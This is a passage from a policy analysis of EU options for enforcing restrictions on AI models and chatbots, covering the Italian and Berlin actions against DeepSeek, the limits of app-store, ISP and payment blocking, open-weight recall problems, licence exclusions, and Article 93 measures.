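The order against DeepSeek achieved much less. On 28 January 2025 the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot for information. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, that EU data protection law did not apply to them, and that they had removed the app from Italian stores. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), officials found on 30 January that the app was gone. But the website still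 worked, and people with existing accounts could log in without a VPN.

The Garante banned the processing of Italians' data that day, again under Article 58(2)(f). The order bound only the two DeepSeek companies, not app stores or internet providers. Disobeying it is a crime in Italy, but that is a limited threat to managers in China. The ban was still in force a year later.

OpenAI was building a paid business in Europe, whereas DeepSeek's chatbot was free, so losing Italian users cost DeepSeek little or no revenue. Yet DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea, where it suspended downloads at the regulator's request. *DeepSeek One Year Later* suggests that South Korea's regulator had a more credible enforcement record and that the South Korean market may have mattered more to DeepSeek than any single European country.

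### App stores

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, tried to act against DeepSeek through the app stores. She could have fined the company but decided not to because the penalty would have been unenforceable in China, according to The Edge Singapore.

On 6 May 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending users' data to China, meet the legal conditions for sending it, or remove its app from German app stores. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June the Commissioner reported the app as illegal content to the Apple and Google companies that run the stores in Europe (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). The report relied on Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which requires hosting services to accept such reports and decide what to do about them.

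Apple and Google refused to block the app. Article 16 does not oblige a store to remove reported content. A store that ignores a report can lose its protection from liability, but only if it could tell without detailed legal analysis that the content is illegal.

Kamp's complaint did need such analysis. It alleged a breach of Article 46(1) of the GDPR, which restricts transfers of personal data outside the EU. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises an argument by the law professor Theodore Christakis that this was the wrong provision because, under official EU guidance, a foreign company that collects data directly from its users is not making a "transfer". If Christakis is right, the stores had a reasonable ground for refusing, even though DeepSeek may have broken other data protection rules.

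In its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection announced a complaint through the stores' complaint systems under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act. If that failed, the office could use out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21, but the outcome would not bind the stores. No result appears to be public.

The Commission would be in a stronger position than Kamp if it had already decided that a model had to leave the EU market. It could attach that decision to its report, and the stores would find it much harder to argue that the law was unclear. But they could still refuse and wait for a court to rule.

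Christakis recommends a binding order under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act as a last resort against uncooperative companies with no base in the EU. But Article 9 only regulates how national authorities and courts issue such orders. The power to issue them has to come from another law, and the AI Act does not provide it for breaches of the rules on models, because only the Commission supervises those rules.

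The AI Office has a better option if the app is a chatbot built on its maker's own model. The Office then has the powers of a market surveillance authority, including those in Article 14(4)(k) of the EU's 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation. If a product presents a serious risk and no other effective remedy is available, the authority can demand the removal of content about the product from a website or app. If nobody complies, it can require online service providers to restrict access.

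Nobody appears to have used this power against a chatbot. It would not help against a provider that had only failed to document its model, because missing documentation is not a serious risk. It also would not stop other companies from offering the same model.

### Internet providers

European internet providers could not voluntarily block a chatbot at the Commission's request. The EU's 2015 regulation on open internet access forbids them to block any service, even an unlawful one, unless a law, a court or a competent authority requires it, with narrow exceptions for security and congestion.

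The Digital Services Act lets national regulators ask a court to temporarily block access to an online service. This power applies to breaches of that Act by services such as social networks and hosting companies, and the breach must involve a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. An AI provider's failure to assess its model's risks would not qualify.

*Why Europe Could Block X Over Grok Scandal But Probably Won't* (Bennett, 2026) explains why even the available powers are hard to use. Bennett, who used to work for the British communications regulator Ofcom, wrote it after X users created sexual images of real people with the site's Grok chatbot. In *UPC Telekabel Wien* (2014), a case about a film piracy website, the EU's Court of Justice held that blocking must be strictly targeted so that people can still reach lawful information. That requirement is hard to meet when blocking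 a large social network or a general-purpose chatbot, because most of what people do on them is lawful.

Blocking a model across the EU would also require action in 27 countries with different court procedures, and some regulators might not support it. Many users would evade the block. Bennett cites Ofcom's finding that the number of daily VPN users in the UK rose to 1.5 million in the month after new age checks began in 2025.

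These problems let some users get around a block, but blocking can still reduce use of a service. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines restricted access to Grok for several weeks, according to the VPN seller Surfshark. Occasional chatbot users may switch to a competitor rather than install a VPN.

The EU's one much stronger instrument is sanctions. In March 2022 it used a sanctions regulation to ban the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik. The regulation also bound internet providers and online platforms, and no court had to approve each block. But sanctions require a foreign policy reason and the agreement of all member state governments, so they would suit a model used in a hostile state's operations far better than one with poor documentation.

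### Cloud companies, hosting sites and payment services

If an American cloud company sells access to a Chinese open model from a data centre in Frankfurt, the model's provider is normally the Chinese laboratory that developed it. EU officials could therefore ask the cloud company to drop the model, but could not use Article 93 to order it to do so.

The cloud company might well agree. It has other business in Europe, perhaps including government contracts, and one model among hundreds brings in little of its revenue. But it might refuse if the model were popular or if the laboratory threatened to sue for breach of contract.

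A model-download site such as Hugging Face is a hosting service under the Digital Services Act, so the Commission could report a model there as illegal content. The site could delete the files or block downloads from European internet addresses. But other users could re-upload the files under a new name, and Chinese sites outside the Commission's practical reach could keep offering them.

The AI Act also does not let the Commission stop banks and card companies from processing payments to a provider. Other laws contain such powers. For example, Germany's gambling authority can forbid payments to illegal gambling websites, and Bennett notes that Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies to stop serving a website that persistently breaks British online safety law.

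The Commission could achieve something similar by collecting a fine from the subscription money that a card company in the EU owes the provider. A provider that never receives what its EU subscribers pay has little reason to keep serving them. This would not work against free chatbots, and a provider could switch to a payment company outside the EU.

### European businesses that build on the model

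If a German company has built a recruitment tool on a banned model, the Commission cannot order it to stop using the model unless the company has become a provider by modifying the model. National authorities can act against the tool only if the tool itself is dangerous or breaks the rules on AI systems. Removing the model from the market would not automatically make every product built on it illegal.

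Larger businesses would probably stop using the model anyway, because their lawyers would worry about liability and their customers would ask questions. A small firm running the model on its own computers would feel less pressure to stop, and officials might never learn that it was using the model.

Public authorities can at least restrict which AI models their staff use on government devices. Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and the Czech Republic have done this with DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later*. They did not need to prove a breach of any AI law, because an employer can choose its own software.

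### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

A model's weights are files. A user who has copied them can run the model without an internet connection, an account or any contact with the developer. The developer cannot turn the copies off and usually has no list of who has them. Even if it complied fully with a recall by deleting its own files and announcing the recall, the model would still run on thousands of other computers.

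The number of copies can grow quickly. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after it released its R1 model in January 2025, according to figures from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation quoted in *DeepSeek One Year Later*. Users also compress models, combine them and train them further. By September 2025, 63% of new modified models on the site were based on Chinese models. Many of these have different names from the originals, and few of their makers used enough computing power to become providers under the Commission's guidelines.

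The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection describes the same problem in data protection law. If a model has absorbed someone's personal data during training, removing the data may require deleting or retraining the model and, if it has been published, every copy of it. The office concludes that people must be able to object before training begins.

Running a model on European computers stops users' questions from going to China, but the Cross-Border Data Forum points out that security weaknesses in the weights remain. A newer version would fix these only for users who chose to install it.

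The Commission can therefore do the most about an open model before its release. In an urgent case, it could use interim measures at that stage, if their legal basis holds. It would first need to know the release was coming, and the laboratory would have to obey. After release, officials can ask hosting sites to remove the main copies. They can also warn users and publish tests that businesses can run on the versions they have.

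### When a developer excludes the EU

A developer can also leave the EU market by changing its contracts or licence to exclude the EU. If the exclusion is clear, a company that brings the model into the EU inside its own product counts as the model's provider under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

The licences for Tencent's Hunyuan and Meta's Llama models show how much the wording matters. The Hunyuan licence does not apply in the EU and forbids use of the models or their output there. A company in Seoul that ignored these terms and sold an app built on Hunyuan in Germany would probably become the model's provider. Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 deny companies and individuals based in the EU the right to use the models that process images, but this restriction does not cover European users of products that contain those models.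 The same company in Seoul could therefore sell an app built on Llama 4 in Germany without breaking the restriction, and Meta would struggle to argue that it had clearly excluded the EU.

The rule can help the Commission if the company that brings the model into the EU has offices or assets in Europe. That company would need technical documentation that it doesn't have and could not easily write, because it did not train the model. Its safest choice would be to use another model, which would keep the excluded model off the market without a dispute with the developer.

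It also tempts developers to exclude the EU on paper while knowing that European companies download their models every day. The Commission would then have to pursue many small businesses or show that the exclusion was not genuine. Changing the licence should not release a developer from duties for a model it has already placed on the EU market, although the guidelines do not settle every such case.

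### Models that companies have withheld or delayed

Companies have often kept AI products out of the EU without any order to do so.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, now Gemini | Arrived in July 2023, about four months after its first release | Privacy questions from Ireland's regulator |
| Meta AI assistant | Paused in June 2024, launched in March 2025 | Irish regulator's objections to training on users' posts |
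| Meta's Llama models that process images | EU companies and individuals excluded since 2024 | "Unpredictable" European regulation |
| Apple's Siri AI | Unavailable on iPhones and iPads as of September 2026 | Digital Markets Act |

Most of these companies blamed data protection or competition law rather than the AI Act, and they had an interest in blaming regulation. *Warum Siri AI auf deutschen iPhones vorerst gesperrt bleibt* (Retail-News, 2026) reports that Apple attributes the absence of Siri AI to the Digital Markets Act, while the Commission criticises Apple for not making its devices work properly with competing assistants. Both accounts can be true, since Apple may prefer withholding a feature to opening its system to competitors.

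The delays still disadvantaged European users, who got some products months late, and European developers, who could not legally build on some of Meta's models. A strict restriction under the AI Act could lead other companies to release new models in Europe last, especially small laboratories that would earn less in the European market than they would spend on legal work.

### Whether the EU would use its strongest lever

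Restricting a model could put more pressure on a provider than fining it. The Commission does not have to locate the provider's assets, and the provider loses revenue every day until it complies. Italy's 2023 order led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month, whereas a court later annulled Italy's €15 million fine against the company. A restriction would be most useful against a company that sells to many people in the EU from abroad but has no assets there for a court to seize.

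That company is also the hardest to cut off if it refuses to block Europeans itself. The AI Act gives the Commission no power over the app stores, payment companies and internet providers that connect the company to its customers. The threat of losing the EU market works only if the company wants European customers. *DeepSeek One Year Later* argues that DeepSeek grew worldwide while treating Western markets as optional, which undermines the usual assumption that access to Europe is too valuable to lose.

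Sceptics also doubt that the Commission would dare to restrict an important American model. Hospitals, banks and software firms may have built it into their daily work. Italian programmers recovered from the ChatGPT ban within days, but a company whose product is built on OpenAI's API cannot ask all its customers to use a VPN. After American export controls interrupted access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, the EU would be reluctant to cause a similar interruption. Restricting the model could also provoke American tariffs. Restricting Chinese models instead would be easier politically, but could make Europe more dependent on American ones.

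The sceptics are probably right about a complete ban on a model that millions of Europeans already use. But Article 93 also allows the Commission to request narrower restrictions. It could ask a provider to delay a new model, stop accepting new customers or switch off one dangerous capability while existing services continue. South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek downloads led to changes even though existing users kept access. A new release has no established users in Europe, so delaying it would cause much less disruption than withdrawing a model that people already rely on.
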